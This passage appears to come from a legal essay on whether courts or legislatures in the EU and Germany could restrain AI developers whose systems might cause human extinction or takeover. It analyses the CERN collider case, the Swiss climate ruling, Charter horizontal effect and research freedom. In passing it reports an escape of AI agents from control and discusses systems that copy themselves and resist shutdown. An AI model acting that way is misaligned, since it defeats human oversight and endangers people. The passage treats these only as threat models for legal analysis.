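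She asked the courts to order Germany, one of CERN's 20 member states, to press for a limit on the collider's energy, at least until someone had empirically refuted the danger. She lost in Cologne and on appeal, then filed a complaint with the Constitutional Court.

Most physicists saw no danger. They thought the black holes might never form, and would evaporate immediately if they did. Even stable ones would be harmless, in their view, because cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere. White dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense, also could not exist if tiny black holes could destroy them.

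The German Federal Constitutional Court set out rules that are surprisingly favourable to people who fear a catastrophe. The greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Given the current state of science and technology, an apocalyptic disaster must be practically ruled out as a consequence of a scientific project. If scientists are discussing a comprehensible way it could happen, or experts cannot completely exclude one, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state itself takes part in the dangerous activity, it must refrain from doing so. Only hypothetical chains of events that raise no such reasonable doubt count as residual risk.

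The woman's complaint failed because she did not show what the judges required. A complainant must first give a coherent account of the danger, and then show that the state has taken no precautions or only plainly inadequate ones. Isolated warnings are not enough. The complainant must address the evidence against her account and argue at an adequate technical level. She cannot rely on assumptions that contradict the established knowledge of the field, or on chains of events that nobody can check independently.

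Her account relied partly on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which she admitted nobody had published or even outlined. She also wanted the state to disprove her warning before she had made it plausible. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), a news report on the ruling, the Court found that she could not coherently explain how the disaster would happen.

She had to explain the disaster she feared, however large it was. The judges worried that people could otherwise stop any research they disliked by inventing a catastrophe. They also held that courts cannot settle scientific controversies. The government must consider every defensible scientific view but need not follow each one, and courts only check how it has done its job. In this case, the government had assessed the risk and concluded, like most physicists, that there was none.

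An American court also dismissed a suit over the Large Hadron Collider, brought by Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer from Hawaii, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist. Zyga (2010), in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*, reports that the suit failed because the plaintiffs had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and because the United States did not control the collider.

### What warnings from AI developers change

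Most experts in the field contradicted the collider's critics, whereas the resident could quote people who build AI. One is Dario Amodei, whose estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes very badly appears in the Californian complaint of November 2026. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* on 23 September 2026 that technology chief executives were urging the United Nations to act. A court could hardly dismiss these as isolated warnings from people who do not understand the technology.

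They also bring the resident's case closer to *Kalkar*. The German Federal Constitutional Court explained in 2010 that nobody in the nuclear cases had disputed that deadly radioactivity existed. The parties disputed whether engineers could control it, whereas the collider's critics had to show that there was anything to control. AI is somewhere in between, because a system able to kill everyone may not exist, but the resident can cite an actual failure of control as well as theory. That failure is the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which the Californian complaint describes.

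A judge could still find gaps in this evidence. Amodei was estimating how AI as a whole might turn out, and "very badly" covers more than extinction. His figure is also a personal judgment, so the resident would need technical evidence of how a system could acquire dangerous abilities and why safeguards might fail. Developers may benefit from making their products sound powerful, although a warning that could lead to regulation is more credible than one that has no downside for them.

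The resident would then have to connect this evidence to the defendant. A small company might announce that it will replace humanity even though it lacks the computing power to train anything dangerous. The announcement would prove the company's intent but would be weak evidence of its ability to act on it. If the company said it planned a peaceful handover, it could also argue that its project threatens nobody's life. The resident would have to answer that a system capable of taking over could kill people whatever its makers had planned.

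If the resident proved a credible danger, the 2010 rules would require suitable precautions, but not necessarily a ban. For most developers, the state could order testing, security measures and outside supervision. Such measures are a less convincing answer to a company that wants its system to take over, because precautions that worked would defeat the project. For that company, the requirement that an apocalyptic outcome be practically ruled out would come close to a ban. However, a chamber of the Court wrote these rules in an order refusing to hear a complaint, and they did not affect the result, so a later court could easily narrow them.

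A more modest order, requiring the government to assess the risk, is more plausible. The judges held that the authorities must use the available knowledge and carry out an expert risk analysis. If the German government had never assessed projects like the company's, the resident could ask a court to make it do so. A government that had assessed them and found the danger negligible would be in a much stronger position, though it would have to explain why it disagreed with so many people in the industry.

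### The Swiss climate case

Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz is an association of more than 2,000 older women in Switzerland, whose average age is 73. The association and four individual women argued that the state was doing too little about climate change, which exposes older people to particularly dangerous heatwaves. Swiss courts refused to examine the substance of their complaint. In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights held by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life.

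The judges examined Swiss law. Switzerland had aimed to cut its emissions by 20 per cent between 1990 and 2020, but its emissions from 2013 to 2020 averaged only about 11 per cent below the 1990 level. Voters had rejected a new law in 2021, and the legislation that followed set no targets for 2025 to 2030. The state also had not worked out a carbon budget (the total amount it could still emit) or any equivalent limit.

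The judges held that states have little discretion over whether to fight climate change and what goals to set, but a lot over how to reach them. They did not tell Switzerland which emissions to cut. This distinction would help the resident, because a court could find that a state lacks adequate rules on catastrophic AI without having to write the rules itself.

But the judges justified this strict review of Switzerland's goals with evidence and commitments that have no obvious equivalent in AI. They relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, and Switzerland did not dispute its findings. States had also promised in treaties to limit warming and become carbon neutral. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about the probability of extinction from AI, and governments have not agreed on a comparable safety target.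 In an AI case, a court would probably leave states more discretion over their goals as well as their methods.

Causation might be simpler to prove than in the Swiss climate case. Greenhouse gases come from countless sources, and Switzerland produces only part of them, though the judges held that this did not excuse it from doing its share. The AI company is a single source in one place that the state could stop, like the particular factory or waste site people complained about in older environmental cases. But if a company elsewhere were about to build the same system, the resident would have to show that stopping this company had a real prospect of reducing the danger.

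The judges did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life. A claim under that right generally requires a "real and imminent" risk, meaning a serious and ascertainable threat that is reasonably close in space and time. The judges accepted that this test must take account of how irreversible climate change may be. A resident who relied on expert predictions of an AI disaster within a few years might meet the test, but one who feared an AI takeover in the next century probably would not. The right to private life is broader because it protects health, well-being and quality of life. It might cover a permanent loss of control to AI that seriously affected how people lived, even if nobody died.

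### Everyone's danger is nobody's case

The four individual women lost. The European Court of Human Rights does not allow an *actio popularis*, a case brought in the public interest by someone who is not personally affected. Because climate change affects everyone, the judges feared that a generous rule on who can sue would let almost anybody challenge general policy. To bring a climate case, an individual must therefore have especially serious exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for personal protection.

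The women had shown that heatwaves affected their lives, but the judges thought they could adapt and that none had a critical medical condition that available measures could not relieve. One had asthma but had never seen a doctor about the heat. The Court also hears complaints about future violations only in highly exceptional circumstances, and applicants need reasonable and convincing evidence that the violation will probably affect them personally.

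The resident would almost certainly have the same problem, since a machine that might kill everyone threatens the resident no more than the neighbours. Oddly, a person can find it harder to sue over a danger to the whole world than over a polluting factory next door. German law is less strict on this point. The German Federal Constitutional Court rejected the collider complaint as incoherent, but did not object that everyone else on Earth faced the same danger.

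In Strasbourg, the resident might do better by joining an association. The association must be lawfully established, have the purpose of defending people's human rights and be able to represent those at risk, but its members need not qualify as victims. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* welcomes this rule as a step towards getting climate claims heard in court, but argues that the ruling effectively shuts out individuals.

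An association opposing AI takeover would still have to persuade the judges to extend the rule. They adopted it specifically for climate change, citing the problem's complexity, the burden it places on later generations and the treaties in which states call it a common concern of humankind. The first two reasons apply quite well to AI, but for the third the association would need a source other than the climate treaties.

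The interests of future generations could strengthen a claim brought by living people, even though future generations have no claim of their own. The European Court of Human Rights said that states' legal obligations extend to people now alive. But it saw an added reason for judicial review in the fact that later generations cannot take part in today's decisions and that politicians may sacrifice long-term needs to short-term interests. This reasoning applies to a loss of control that binds people's descendants, but not to peaceful replacement, which leaves no later generation to carry the burden.

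### Are judges the right people to decide?

Judge Eicke, who cast the only vote against the finding on private life, agreed that climate change was urgent but doubted that his court could help. Switzerland's latest report to the UN climate bodies was 297 pages long, and 21 specialists had reviewed an earlier set of its data. A human rights court has no comparable staff. He also feared that litigation would distract governments, and that the laws in dispute would often have changed by the time judges ruled on them. This last objection is even more serious for the resident, because AI develops much faster than climate law.

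Elected politicians are also considering the question. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links bills in the United States and Britain to fears that powerful systems will escape human control. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, more than 70 British MPs and peers supported a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, but the government said it was not the right approach. The resident could cite the bills to show that lawmakers take the danger seriously, but a judge might equally see a political disagreement that parliament should settle. Even the majority in the Swiss case wrote that possible "existential risks for humankind" do not remove the need to weigh competing interests democratically.

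Winning would not guarantee quick action either. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's governments, checks whether states comply with Strasbourg judgments. KlimaSeniorinnen Switzerland and Greenpeace Switzerland complained in a press release, *Implementation of the KlimaSeniorinnen-Judgement* (2025), that Switzerland still had no credible carbon budget 17 months after the ruling. Averchenkova was still sending the Committee advice on the case in August 2026, in *National climate advisory bodies* (2026). Such a procedure could easily come too late if an AI company expected to finish training a model in a year.

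The reply to these objections is that courts usually act after the harm, but after extinction nobody would be left to sue, pay or receive compensation. Parliament could not correct its mistake, and judges could not enforce the right to life. The German Federal Constitutional Court accepted part of this argument in the collider case. It did not make the woman wait for a full trial in the lower courts, because the collider would probably reach the energy she feared before a final judgment, and if she was right, her rights would be lost for good.

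The Court was right to require a coherent account of the danger first, because the fact that a harm would be irreversible is not evidence that it will happen. Once there is such an account, irreversibility matters. When the Constitutional Court considers an urgent order, it normally compares the harm of wrongly refusing the order with the harm of wrongly granting it. A company that a court had wrongly stopped could resume training its AI later, though its investors would lose money and patients might wait longer for new medicines. If the court wrongly let the company continue, the harm could be permanent. In 2010, the judges did not have to make this comparison because the complaint was inadmissible.

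## Whether the Charter binds private AI developers: Egenberger and Bauer

Governments have discretion in how they fulfil a duty to protect, which is an obstacle to a claim against the state. The resident could try to avoid that problem by suing the company and arguing that its project violates Article 1 of the Charter. This would work only if Article 1 has horizontal direct effect, meaning that it binds one private party in a dispute with another without further legislation. Since 2018, the Court of Justice has accepted that some Charter rights have this effect. The leading cases are about employment, and none is about dignity.

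### The objection from Article 51

Article 51 lists the EU institutions and the member states, but not companies, among those the Charter binds. Advocate General Trstenjak concluded in 2011 that private parties therefore cannot enforce the Charter against each other (Costamagna and Grossio 2026, *Fundamental Rights and the Horizontal Enforcement of the EU Labour Legislation*). In 2018, Advocate General Bobek defended the omission of private parties. He argued that bills of rights are vague, and that people need to know in advance what the law requires of them. He thought judges who derived private parties' duties directly from such texts would be doing the legislature's work, and he warned of "extreme forms of judicial creativity".

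Advocate General Cruz Villalón had taken the opposite view in 2013. Before the Charter became binding in 2009, the Court had let workers rely on an unwritten general principle, the ban on age discrimination, against private employers. If the Charter could not have the same effect, writing such principles into it would have reduced people's protection.

In *Bauer* (2018), the Court of Justice held that Article 51 does not address whether private individuals may have to comply with the Charter, and so does not rule this out in every case. A claimant still has to show that the particular Charter article they rely on imposes a duty on private parties.

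### From staff consultation to paid leave

The claimants failed in *Association de médiation sociale* (2014). A French association was in dispute with a trade union over a staff representative the union had appointed. French law let employers exclude workers on certain subsidised contracts from the staff count that determined whether an employer had to set up bodies representing employees. This breached an EU directive. But a directive binds states, not private parties, and Agence Europe reported in *Article 27 of CFREU does not suffice to disapply national provisions* that the French statute could not be interpreted to comply with the directive.

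The union side therefore relied on Article 27 of the Charter, which guarantees workers information and consultation "under the conditions provided for by Union law and national laws and practices". The Court of Justice held that this article needs more specific legislation to be fully effective, so nobody can invoke it against a private party, even in combination with the directive. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Does the EU Rights Charter apply to private disputes?* (2014), the remaining option was to sue the state for damages.

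*Egenberger* (2018) had the opposite result. In 2012, Vera Egenberger applied for a job at a Protestant organisation in Germany that required church membership (Siebold 2025, *Holy Orders or Higher Law?*). She was not a church member, did not get the job, and sued for discrimination. The Court of Justice held that the ban on religious discrimination in Article 21 is mandatory as a general principle of EU law and "sufficient in itself" to give people a right they can use against each other. It held the same of Article 47, the right to effective judicial protection. If a German court could not interpret German law in line with these articles, it had to disapply the German law.

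The Court extended this reasoning to paid leave in two judgments on 6 November 2018. In *Bauer*, German law let a worker's unused leave lapse on death, so the heirs received nothing for it. In *Max-Planck*, Tetsuji Shimizu stood to lose leave because he had not applied for it in time. Article 31(2) of the Charter gives "every worker" the right to paid annual leave, without the reference to national conditions found in Article 27. The Court therefore held that the right's existence is "mandatory and unconditional" and that legislation is needed only for details such as the exact number of days. It added that a worker's right to paid leave by its very nature implies an obligation on the employer to grant it.

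A Charter provision binds private parties if it is mandatory and unconditional, so that it confers a right without further legislation, and if the situation falls within a field covered by EU law.

Costamagna and Grossio show that courts apply the test more mechanically than its wording suggests. The Court usually calls a right mandatory if it corresponds to a general principle of EU law, and the requirement that a right be mandatory has never decided a case. To judge whether a right is unconditional, the Court checks whether a clause makes it depend on conditions in EU or national law. The Court takes the detail of a right from a directive that gives it concrete form, and has never required the Charter right itself to be clear and precise. Nobody could have worked out from the few words of Article 31(2) that an employer must pay a dead worker's heirs, but the Court could rely on the Working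 Time Directive and its earlier rulings on it.

### Does Article 1 pass?

If the test were only about wording, Article 1 would pass easily, and the resident would have a stronger article than the trade union did. The phrase "must be respected and protected" is mandatory, and no clause refers to conditions in national law. The Court has also treated dignity as a general principle of EU law since *Omega*.

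Some lawyers would welcome this result. Rossi (2019), a judge of the Court of Justice, has relied on the Charter's preamble to support horizontal effect. According to the preamble, enjoying the rights entails duties to other persons, which is hard to explain if the rights concern only public authorities. Even someone who rejects horizontal effect for most rights could accept it for dignity, on the ground that a person's worth does not depend on who attacks it. A private employer who keeps workers locked up in filthy barracks degrades them just as a prison governor would.

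That example shows how Article 1 might bind private parties. The victim is in front of the court, the degradation is severe, and a judge can say what the employer must stop doing. In the AI company's case, a judge would have to decide whether the company must abandon the project or may continue with an off switch, how capable a system may become, and whether a project that harms nobody violates dignity at all, and the words "respected and protected" in Article 1 do not settle these questions.

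The Court used a directive to fill similar gaps in the leave cases, but no directive spells out what dignity requires of companies that want to replace humanity. Costamagna and Grossio report that some scholars would also require an "immediate and essential" link between the Charter right and the legislation that supplies its content. On one account, the legislation must aim to safeguard that right and must match it, so a passing reference to dignity in a directive's preamble would not be enough.

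The remedy also differs. Egenberger and the claimants in the leave cases wanted a court to set aside a national rule that blocked their claims. They could then claim, for example, compensation or a payment for leave under ordinary employment law. The resident has no such rule to challenge. The problem is that no rule prohibits the project, and a court cannot create one by disapplying another, so Article 1 would have to supply the whole prohibition.

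Absolute rights are also hard to apply in private disputes, where both sides usually have rights. In *Egenberger*, the Court of Justice said that national courts could still weigh competing rights and apply proportionality, and that they had to take account of the balance the EU legislature had already struck. Dignity is absolute and cannot be weighed in this way, so the Court has a good reason to limit any horizontal effect of Article 1 to clear cases of degradation.

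If the company planned forced extinction, the resident would have a stronger case by also relying on Article 2, the right to life. Article 2 also contains no reference to national conditions, and a duty not to kill is much easier to specify than a duty to respect dignity. But the company would not yet have killed anyone, so the court would still have to decide how much risk a private party may create.

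### Rulings from 2024 to 2026

No known judgment or Advocate General's opinion from these years applied Article 1 between private parties. Ćapeta's 2025 opinion in *Commission v Hungary* did not have to consider what dignity requires of companies, because the case was against a state.

*Makeleio* (June 2025) came closer, since it concerned broadcasters. The European rights newsletter europeanrights.eu summarises it as a case about national legislation that required media service providers to respect human dignity and prohibited degrading content. The legislation did not apply to providers that broadcast only over the internet. Because the duty came from a statute, the case shows that parliaments can make companies respect dignity without horizontal direct effect, though only by passing legislation.

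The most important recent development is *K.L.* (2024), which concerned Article 47. A Polish law required employers to give reasons when they dismissed permanent staff, but not fixed-term staff. The Court held that a worker who receives no reasons may be unable to judge whether a dismissal is unjustified, or to prepare a challenge. National courts therefore had to disapply the law even in a dispute with a private employer. Costamagna and Grossio think it is too early to say whether *K.L.* starts a new line of cases, but they suggest that workers might use its reasoning to obtain information about the automated systems that digital platforms use to manage them.

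Article 47 protects access to a court for people who already have a right under EU law, but it cannot create that right for a resident who fears for humanity's future. If EU law gave the resident some right against AI developers, *K.L.* might help in obtaining the safety information needed to enforce it.

### A field covered by EU law

The resident would also need an applicable rule of EU law other than the Charter, as the European e-Justice Portal explains. The employment cases easily met this requirement because German and French statutes implemented directives. The resident would probably have to rely on the AI Act, and the argument would depend on how far the Act covers a company that is only training a system.

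This puts the resident at odds with a government that wants to help. To defend a national ban, Germany would have to argue that the AI Act does not regulate such training, but the resident's Charter claim depends on the Act, or some other EU rule, covering it.

The AI Act also differs from the legislation in the employment cases because it is a regulation, and regulations can bind companies directly. The Court turned to the Charter in those cases largely because directives cannot bind companies in this way. If the Act prohibited the project, the prohibition would bind the company without Article 1. If the Act covered the project without prohibiting it, the company would argue that the legislature had already balanced the competing interests, and *Egenberger* requires national courts to take that balance into account.

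### Egenberger in the German Constitutional Court

After the Court of Justice ruled, the Federal Labour Court decided in Egenberger's favour. Her opponent complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the decision violated the church's right to govern itself, and on 29 September 2025 the Constitutional Court quashed it and sent the case back. FCJP (2025), a Bosnian centre for public law, reports that the Constitutional Court still accepted the primacy of EU law, since the Court of Justice had not exceeded its powers. A German court could therefore hardly refuse to follow a future ruling on Article 1 merely because that ruling bound private parties.

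The decision also clarifies which constitution applies. According to *Der Egenberger-Beschluss des BVerfG vom 29. September 2025* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025), a briefing for German members of parliament, the Charter takes precedence over the Basic Law where EU law fully determines the outcome. Where EU law leaves states some choice, the Constitutional Court generally still reviews German law against the Basic Law. If the AI Act left states such a choice, a resident in Germany could argue from the Basic Law's dignity clause as well as from the Charter.

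The judges resolved the dispute by balancing. The more a post matters to the church's religious identity, the more weight its membership requirement has, and for less important posts protection against discrimination tends to prevail. This rule offers no guidance for a claim based on dignity, which cannot be outweighed. Verfassungsblog's *Zwei Schritte vor, zwei zurück* (2025) welcomes the decision as progress on the effect of equality rights in private law but criticises how it balances church autonomy against protection from discrimination.

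Litigation can also be slow. Thirteen years passed between Egenberger's job application and the Constitutional Court's decision, which did not end the case. A company could train several generations of AI systems in that time.

### Reading private law in the light of dignity

National courts can give the Charter some effect between private parties without applying it directly, because they must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as their accepted methods allow, considering the whole body of domestic law. *Human Dignity as a Principle of Interpretation of European Union Law* (Neagoe, 2025) recommends that judges use dignity in this way. A court deciding whether an AI developer had been negligent could then, for instance, demand more care when people's dignity was at stake. But the duty to interpret national law in line with EU law also applies only within the field of EU law,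 and it does not let a judge contradict a clear statute or create one where none exists.

German law has a similar doctrine that does not depend on EU law. In 1950 Erich Lüth, a press official in Hamburg, called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. The new film's producer and distributor obtained an injunction against Lüth under section 826 of the Civil Code, which makes people liable for intentionally harming others in a way that offends good morals. In *Lüth* (1958), the Federal Constitutional Court overturned the injunction. It held that the basic rights form an objective order of values that influences all areas of law, including the law that governs disputes between private parties, so the civil court should have considered Lüth's freedom of expression when it decided what good morals required.

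Lawyers call this indirect effect. The private party's duty still comes from the Civil Code, but the constitution affects how judges interpret it. A court could consider dignity in a case against the AI company because "good morals" is vague enough to include it. If the company had announced that it wanted to end humanity, the intention required by section 826 would also be unusually easy to prove.

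However, section 826 still requires harm to someone. A court could use dignity, perhaps even the dignity of the species, to condemn the company's purpose, but if the plan was truly peaceful, the resident could show no harm. In *Lüth*, moreover, the court relied on the constitution to overturn an injunction and protect a person's freedom to act, whereas the resident wants to use it to support an injunction that takes such freedom away. German courts do use basic rights to support injunctions, above all to protect personality rights against the press, but the claimants in those cases are particular people whose own reputation or privacy is at stake.

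### An injunction against a developer in the EU

If the danger is to life, the resident may not need to rely on dignity. When there is a concrete threat of unlawful injury to someone's life, health or property, German civil courts can order the person responsible to refrain before any injury happens. The claim is against whoever creates the danger, so the court does not have to defer to a government's policy choice as it would if the state were the defendant. The claimant also does not have to be in more danger than the neighbours, which was the obstacle for individuals in Strasbourg.

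A Peruvian farmer, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, brought a claim of this kind against the German energy company RWE. He argued that its emissions had helped to melt a glacier above his town, and that it should pay a share of the cost of protecting his house from a flood. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter can in principle be liable for such dangers, even on another continent. But it dismissed his claim because experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at only about one per cent.

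The resident could argue that a court should accept a lower probability of harm when everyone might die, as the Constitutional Court said in the collider case. With strong evidence about this company's system and computing power, a court might prohibit a particular training run or require safeguards first. If the company disobeyed, German courts could fine it up to 250,000 euros for each breach or detain its managers. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, so the threat of detention would matter more.

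As with a claim against the state, permanent loss of control would support a claim against a private developer only if it threatened people individually. Here, the threat would have to be to their health, property or personality rights. A court is very unlikely to grant an injunction against peaceful replacement. At most, dignity could realistically lead a judge to read an existing duty of care more strictly.

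### Developers outside the EU

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese. The Charter has no separate rule on foreign companies. Its scope follows that of EU law, so if an EU rule covers a foreign company's conduct, for example because the company sells its system in the EU, the Charter can apply too. It would not normally apply to a company that trained a system in Texas and sold nothing in Europe, although the system could still displace Europeans.

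Civil law reaches somewhat further. A German court may be able to hear a claim against a foreign company if the threatened injury would occur in Germany. Under EU rules on cross-border disputes, the law of the place where the damage occurs usually applies, so a judge could interpret German law in light of human dignity even though the engineers worked in California. The Court of Justice has also been somewhat tolerant of orders with effects abroad. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician on Facebook, it held that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering a platform to remove content worldwide, within the limits of international law.

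Enforcement would be the main problem. A German court could collect fines from the company's assets in Germany or stop it from offering its system there, but the court's officers would have no authority at a data centre in Texas. American courts often enforce foreign judgments for money, but they are much less willing to enforce foreign orders to stop an activity, and the Charter does not bind them. Someone who wanted to halt training in the United States would do better to sue there under American law, as the four nonprofit groups did in San Francisco.

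## Freedom of research and enterprise as counterweights to a ban

A company facing a ban on its project could invoke its own fundamental rights. In an EU court, it would rely on Article 13 of the Charter, which protects freedom of research, and Article 16, which protects freedom to conduct a business. In Germany, it could also invoke Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, which protects research in stronger terms. These rights matter most once a parliament has passed a ban, because the company is then the complainant and the state has to justify the ban.

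### Is training an AI system research?

Under Article 13, scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and academic freedom "shall be respected". The official Explanation, reproduced in FRA's *Article 13*, derives this right mainly from freedom of thought and expression. It also allows the limits that the European Convention on Human Rights authorises for free expression, including those that protect public safety, health and other people's rights.

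The drafters' remark that people must exercise freedom of research with regard to human dignity (Article 1) helps the state less than it seems to. Dignity already limits every Charter right, and the drafters did not explain what it forbids scientists to do. A court would still have to find that the project offends dignity before the remark could count against the company.

The company would also have to show that it does research. Kovács (2024), in *Academic freedom in Europe*, distinguishes the right to science, which everyone has, from academic freedom, which belongs to people who do scientific work professionally. She calls an institution academic if it aims to produce new knowledge that is open to scientific criticism, and pursues truth at least partly for its own sake. A firm that keeps its methods secret and sells the results would struggle to meet this definition, though it could still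 rely on the more general freedom of scientific research. Training a large AI system is partly an experiment, since nobody knows exactly what the system will be able to do, and partly a way of manufacturing a product. A court might protect the engineers' freedom to investigate and publish but treat a full-scale training run more like building a factory.

Kovács accepts that states may limit academic freedom to protect other people's rights, to uphold ethical standards (her example is cloning), or to serve a clearly defined public interest such as public health. But she thinks any limit must be unavoidable and narrowly tailored. The Court of Justice allows restrictions on business more readily, so a company would benefit if a court classified its work as research.

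### The Central European University case

The leading judgment on Article 13 is *Commission v Hungary* (C-66/18) from 2020, a separate case from the 2026 judgment of the same name. In April 2017, Hungary rushed through a law on foreign universities. A university based outside the European Economic Area could offer degree courses in Hungary only if the Hungarian government had concluded a treaty with the university's home country. Foreign universities also had to offer courses in their home countries. The main target was the Central European University in Budapest, founded by the financier George Soros and accredited in the United States. The university had moved its main teaching to Vienna by the time the Court ruled against Hungary.

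In a press release, *The conditions introduced by Hungary to enable foreign higher education institutions* (2020), the Court of Justice explained that academic freedom protects institutions as well as individuals. Individuals may do research and publish their results, and universities need autonomy to make this possible. The Court found that Hungary's rules limited that freedom because they were "capable of endangering" the universities' academic work. It did not require proof that any research had stopped, so a research body threatened with a ban would easily meet this threshold.

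Hungary's justifications all failed. It claimed to be protecting public order, but had not shown in any detail that there was a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. It also claimed to be preventing deceptive practices, but the treaty requirement was arbitrary because getting a treaty depended on the political will of the Hungarian authorities. And requiring universities to offer courses in their home country could not ensure good teaching in Hungary, because what a university teaches in one country does not determine the quality of its teaching in another.

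Since the rules did not serve their stated aims, the judges never had to weigh academic freedom against a serious public interest. The judgment therefore gives no guidance on how to weigh research against human survival. Under its reasoning, though, a government that bans AI training would need specific evidence of danger and a ban that addresses that danger. A licensing scheme could also be vulnerable if ministers could refuse permission to train an AI system as they pleased, because a court might compare it to Hungary's treaty requirement.

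Like the rest of the Charter, Article 13 binds member states only when they implement EU law. ERAC's *Promoting and protecting the freedom of scientific research as a core value*, a paper for an EU advisory committee, notes this gap. According to the extracts in FRA's *CJEU Case C-66/18 / Judgment*, the Charter applied to Hungary partly because states implement EU law when they carry out the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, to which the EU is a party. An American or Chinese developer might therefore be able to use trade law to invoke the Charter against a national ban.

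On 2 December 2026, the European Commission proposed a law to close the gap by protecting scientific freedom, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas propone blindar la libertad científica y ligar fondos a planes* (2026). *The EU’s ERA Act will protect research freedom* (Maassen and Palmowski, 2026) reports that under the proposal researchers could choose their own questions, and public authorities could not make those questions subject to political or ideological approval. If the proposal becomes law, the company might argue that a ban on "AI meant to replace humanity" is this kind of ideological control. A ban on training above a certain capability would be easier to defend, because anyone could still study whether machines should replace people, and only a dangerous way of studying it would be prohibited.

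### The stronger German guarantee

National constitutions differ in how they protect freedom of research. Sweden's protects it "according to rules laid down in law", which leaves a lot to parliament. Article 5 of Germany's Basic Law lists limits on free speech, including general laws and the protection of young people, but none on research. Article 5(3) reads, "Arts and sciences, research and teaching shall be free."

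German courts conclude from this that only another constitutional value can justify restricting research. An ordinary public interest, such as saving jobs from automation, is not enough. Parliament could rely on the right to life to restrict research that threatens forced extinction, and on democracy, which the Basic Law also protects from amendment, to restrict research that threatens permanent loss of control. It would probably need species dignity to restrict research that could lead to peaceful replacement. So the doubtful sentence in the horror film case could matter even to a parliament that has chosen to act, because without it a ban on harmless research into humanity's successors might have no constitutional basis.

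Germany's guarantee of free research, in Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, is less of an obstacle to a ban where scientists do not yet understand a danger. In 2010, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including a public register of fields and liability towards neighbouring farmers, even though the rules burdened research. The judges held that parliament had a special duty of care because scientists had not settled the long-term effects. But parliament had only regulated the crops, not banned them. If the ban came from the EU and left member states no choice, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights would take precedence, and the company could lose the protection of Article 5(3).

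### Sky Österreich and the weaker freedom of business

Article 16 of the Charter lets people run a business, but only in line with EU and national rules. A dispute over football broadcasts shows the effect of this limit. Sky had bought exclusive rights to show Europa League matches in Austria, and said the licence and production cost it several million euros a year. EU law required it to let other broadcasters use extracts of up to 90 seconds in news programmes, and to charge them no more than the extra cost of giving them access. The public broadcaster ORF had agreed to pay Sky 700 euros a minute, but under the EU rule it owed nothing, because giving access cost Sky nothing extra.

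In *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013), the Court of Justice accepted that limiting what Sky could charge other broadcasters interfered with its freedom of contract, but upheld the rule. It inferred from the wording of Article 16 that authorities may subject businesses to a "broad range of interventions" in the public interest. Sky could still broadcast the matches and sell its rights. The legislature did not have to choose a milder rule that let Sky charge more, because it would have worked less well. A higher price might have kept poorer broadcasters from reporting on the matches.

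The Court has also upheld outright bans on products. In *Swedish Match* (2004), it approved the EU's ban on selling snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip, in every member state except Sweden. It reasoned that technical standards and warning labels would still let a harmful product onto the market. The company would reply that Sky kept its business, whereas a ban would end the company's. But the company could still build AI systems other than the most powerful ones, much as a tobacco company can sell products other than snus.

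Money that developers have already spent is a separate issue. In *Sky Österreich*, the EU Court of Justice held that the right to property does not cover mere commercial opportunities, and that Sky could not rely on a contract it had signed after the EU rule came into force. A developer that bought chips after a ban became law would have an equally weak claim. German judges might be more generous to one that had bought them earlier. The constitutional courts of Germany and Austria had both found it disproportionate to make broadcasters give news extracts away, and a case note, *The freedom to conduct a business and the right to receive information*, calls the contrast with the Court of Justice's judgment remarkable. In 2016, Germany's Constitutional Court largely upheld the country's decision to abandon nuclear power after the Fukushima accident, but required compensation for some investments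 that operators had made in reliance on the earlier law.

### Putting a ban through the test

Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, a limit on rights such as these must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. It must also be proportionate, meaning it must be necessary and genuinely serve an objective of general interest or protect other people's rights.

No reported judgment applies this test to a ban on AI development. An example of such a ban would be an EU law prohibiting anyone from training a system that can copy itself to other computers and stop people from shutting it down.

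The state might try to avoid the test by citing Article 54 of the Charter, under which nobody has a right to engage in activity aimed at destroying its rights. A company that planned to kill everyone would fall under this article. One that planned to rule people permanently might too, but one that hoped people would peacefully hand over power would not. Courts rarely use such clauses, and this one would not justify a ban on developers who had no such plans. The EU would still have to defend the ban under Article 52(1).

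The requirement of a basis in law is hard to meet because developers must be able to tell in advance what is forbidden, and nobody can measure a system's abilities before it exists. The EU could use the amount of computing power as a substitute, which is easy to check but would catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones as training methods improve. A better rule would require tests once a training run reached a certain size, and make the developer stop if the system came close to the forbidden abilities. The ban would probably respect the essence of the rights, because it would leave most AI research and nearly all AI business lawful.

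The ban also needs a legitimate aim. Protecting life and public safety clearly qualifies, and so does keeping government under democratic control, since democracy is one of the Union's founding values. Even preventing peaceful replacement might qualify, because an objective of general interest does not require an identifiable victim. This makes the ban easier to defend than the resident's claim, which requires a right that somebody holds.

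Next, the ban must be suitable to achieve its aim. The company would argue that a European ban is pointless if American and Chinese developers carry on, and might even be harmful if the work moved somewhere with weaker safeguards. But a measure can be suitable without solving the whole problem. Stopping even one developer would help, and a ban on selling such systems in the EU would make moving abroad less attractive. Exemptions would do more damage to the case for a ban. If the EU let its own laboratories or armed forces train the same systems, a court would ask whether the EU believed them to be that dangerous. The company would make a similar point about the research exclusions in the AI Act and the Framework Convention.

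Most of the argument would be about necessity, where the company would propose milder measures.

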